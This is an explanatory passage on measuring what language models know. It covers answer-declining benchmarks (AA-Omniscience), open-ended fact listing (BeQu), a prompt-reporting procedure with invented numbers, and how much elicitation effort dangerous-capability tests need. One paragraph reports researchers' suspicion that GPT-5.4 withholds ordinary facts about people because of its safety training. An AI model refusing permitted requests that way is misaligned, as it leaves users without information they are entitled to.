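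Extra effort in eliciting answers can narrow the gap between two models' scores as well as widen it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports an example from outside factual probing, in which AI systems built scaffolding (prompts, rules and code) around a weaker model. Scaffolding raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini-3.5-flash's from 0.761 to 0.871, so the gap between them fell from 0.273 to 0.121. The paper suggests that scaffolding mainly recovers abilities that the weaker model has but uses unreliably. This is plausible for faults such as ignoring the answer format. But the AI systems also used more deterministic code with GPT-5.4-mini than with Gemini, so the code itself may have produced some of the gain. Gains from trained prompts are ambiguous in the same way, since they may come from the model's abilities or from the prompt itself.

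### Guessing and declining

BERT has to rank some word first, but a chat model can decline to answer. Its score then depends partly on how willing it is to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that takes this into account. Its main measure is an index from −100 to 100:

Index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

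The index scores a declined question as zero, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. If a model guesses with probability p of being correct, the guess adds p to its expected number of correct answers, so guessing never lowers its expected accuracy. But the guess changes the expected index in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it raises the index on average only if p is above one half.

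An invented example shows how far the two measures can differ. Model A reliably answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. Model B reliably answers 45 correctly and guesses on the other 55, getting 11 right and 44 wrong. Model B has the higher accuracy, 56% against 50%, but the lower index, 12 against 50.

In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, a different model led on each of three measures:

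| Measure | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Index | GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 44 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | MiniCPM5-1B | 1% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 and answered 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly. GPT-6 Astra must have given fewer wrong answers, at most about 21%, since its accuracy was no higher than 65%. MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters, and its low hallucination rate shows that it almost always declines when it can't answer correctly. The rate doesn't measure how many facts the model has stored.

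At the test's launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models had an index above zero, and the highest was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Comparing these scores directly with later ones needs care, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the scores aren't a result of models having seen the public questions in training.

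### Letting a model state what it knows

A fixed set of questions can also miss facts because nobody thought to ask about them. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave a model only the name of a subject, such as a person or place, and asked for every fact it could produce about that subject. Their benchmark, BeQu, first appeared in May 2026 and has 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. In September and October, they tested 20 models on 500 of those subjects.

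The models returned facts as triples, or an empty list if they didn't know the subject. Another language model compared these triples with reference material, which consisted of the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the reference material supports. Recall is the share of the reference facts that follow from the model's statements. F1 combines the two:

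F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision | Statements contradicted | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 4.7% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 2.8% | 25.0% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 4.1% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 0.160 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 18.2% | 6.7% | 0.117 |

The top three models' F1 scores are not statistically distinguishable, although Gemini 3 Flash has far lower precision and higher recall than the other two. No model had recall above 35%.

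A model with low recall may have learned facts that it doesn't state. With low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects and had a recall of 17.2%. With high effort, it returned only 15 empty lists and its recall rose to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. Its F1 rose from the lowest of nine combinations of model and effort to the highest. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that higher effort mainly lowered its threshold for stating facts. On a separate set of 100 people, GPT-5.4 returned 32 empty lists, but it returned at most 16 for any other type of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it withhold facts about people.

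Newer models can also state fewer facts. In a smaller experiment with an earlier version of the method, F1 was 0.453 for GPT-5.1, 0.284 for GPT-5.2 and 0.507 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2's recall was only 17%, yet on WikiProfile it completed the source text for 92% of the facts. The two tests use different facts, so the gap between these percentages doesn't measure how much GPT-5.2 had learned but didn't state. Still, its low score in the smaller experiment is probably due in large part to leaving out facts it had learned.

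Open-ended prompts also have an elicitation gap. Switching from one open-ended prompt to another raised Llama 4 Scout's F1 from 0.112 to 0.191 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.340 to 0.270. Requiring GPT-5.4 to use a fixed list of relations raised its precision from 54.9% to 77.3% but halved its recall.

A long list of statements is not evidence that a model knows much about a subject. BeQu includes a control of 100 subjects that don't exist, for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

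Precision can understate a model's accuracy because the reference material may not support a true statement. The 20 web documents contain on average only 41% of the information in 200. The reference material supported 67.1% of GPT-5.4's statements, contradicted fewer than 5%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest, so the score doesn't show that a third of the statements were false. The judging model also makes mistakes, and it agreed with people on 83% of a small sample. Companies may change or withdraw the closed models, which would make those results impossible to repeat.

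The list a model produces also varies from run to run. In an earlier study, *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-4.1-mini about ancient Babylon ten times, each time following up the new names in its answers. The runs produced similar numbers of names, about 1,670 on average, but two runs shared only about a third of their combined names when spellings had to match exactly. Llama 4 Scout was still generating after 96 hours and had produced 2.5 million statements, many of them invented. Counting a model's outputs is therefore a poor way to measure its stored knowledge.

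### A reporting procedure

No single number serves all three uses, but a tester can report a few in a fixed order, so that readers can see what each addition to the score required:

1. The mean and spread over several ordinary prompts, written before the test.
2. The score of the best prompt, chosen on separate facts.
3. The oracle score, with the number of prompts.
4. The controls that apply to these scores.

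For a chat model, the report should also give the shares of wrong answers and refusals, and state whether reasoning was on.

In this invented example, a tester wants to know how well a model can name the cities where sculptors were born. The tester has 400 test facts, 200 separate facts for choosing a prompt, and ten handwritten prompts. On the test facts, the prompts score 22%, 26%, 28%, 30%, 32%, 34%, 36%, 38%, 40% and 44%.

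The mean score across prompts is 33%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A tester who used only one prompt would have calculated a standard error of about 2.3 points for 400 facts, which would have suggested much more certainty. That standard error accounts only for the choice of sculptors and leaves out the variation caused by wording.

The prompt that did best on the separate facts scores 40% on the test facts. Another prompt scored 44%, but the tester reports 40% because choosing a prompt by its test score would reward luck. The model gets 240 of the 400 test facts right with at least one of the ten prompts, so the oracle score is 60%. It gets 48 facts, or 12%, right with all ten.

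A control that always gives the most common birthplace in the separate facts scores 15%, so the model clearly does better than that rule. As a control for the oracle score, the tester repeats the test with the sculptors' names swapped. At least one prompt still produces the expected birthplace for 120 facts, including 96 of the 240 that the oracle credited. The test doesn't need a random-network control because the tester chose among fixed sentences and trained nothing.

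| Reported result (invented) | Score | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten prompts | 33% (range 22% to 44%) | How often a user with an ordinary wording gets the right city |
| Best prompt, chosen on separate facts | 40% | What a product with a tuned prompt could achieve |
| Correct with all ten prompts | 12% | How many facts the model gives whatever the wording |
| Oracle, ten prompts | 60% | The most that choosing among these prompts could achieve |
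| Oracle facts that fail the swapped-name control | 36% | The better candidates for stored facts |

The last row contains 240 − 96 = 144 facts. The model may still have guessed some of these from the sculptors' names, and it may store some of the other 96. The tester can therefore say that the model probably stores more facts than the mean suggests, but can't say exactly how many.

### How much elicitation is enough

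The procedure has no rule for when to stop adding prompts. The same problem is more serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, because a company may release a model without safeguards after seeing a low score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference on some tasks than changing the model version.

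In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to measure the score a model could reach with about as much prompting, fine-tuning and computation as a motivated attacker would use. They cite a 2024 study that raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark up to 20-fold, partly by letting the model use tools and reason in writing. But they acknowledge that further improvement is always possible, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues consider this probably too cautious, and they leave open how much effort is right.

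Other safety documents set similar standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that elicitation should match the resources of the attackers the company has in mind, and asks the company to specify those resources. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document their elicitation and submit it, with transcripts, to independent reviewers. It also warns that even fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability a model has.

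When testing for dangerous capabilities, it is sensible to try as hard as an attacker would to elicit them. If a few examples teach a model to do something dangerous, an attacker can supply the same examples, so it hardly matters whether the model had the ability before. This rule doesn't suit factual probing, where the tester needs to know whether the model had already stored the fact.

Instead of choosing one level of effort, a tester can measure how much is needed. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, does this by training prompt vectors, as OptiPrompt does, and counting how many it takes to produce a behaviour. The "conditional distance" of the behaviour is

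C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

where n is the number of vectors, L(n) is the model's loss on the task after training with n vectors, and T is the loss that counts as success. Where there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which adding vectors stops helping.

Small Pythia models needed only four vectors to repeat a single token almost perfectly, but far more to predict chess moves. The 70-million-parameter model's loss fell from 2.99 with no vectors to 1.31 with 16 and 0.99 with 512, then stopped improving. Even the best chess prompts rarely produced valid moves, so Nordby suspects that they mostly taught the model the format. The counts are rough because training was sometimes unstable and limited computing power ended most runs early. On a pathfinding task, two of the models did worse with 64 vectors than with 16.

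Another weakness of this measure for factual prompts is that a few vectors are enough to teach a model the common answers. OptiPrompt did almost as well with five vectors as with ten, so LAMA's facts appear to lie close to BERT's default behaviour, but this doesn't show that BERT had stored them.
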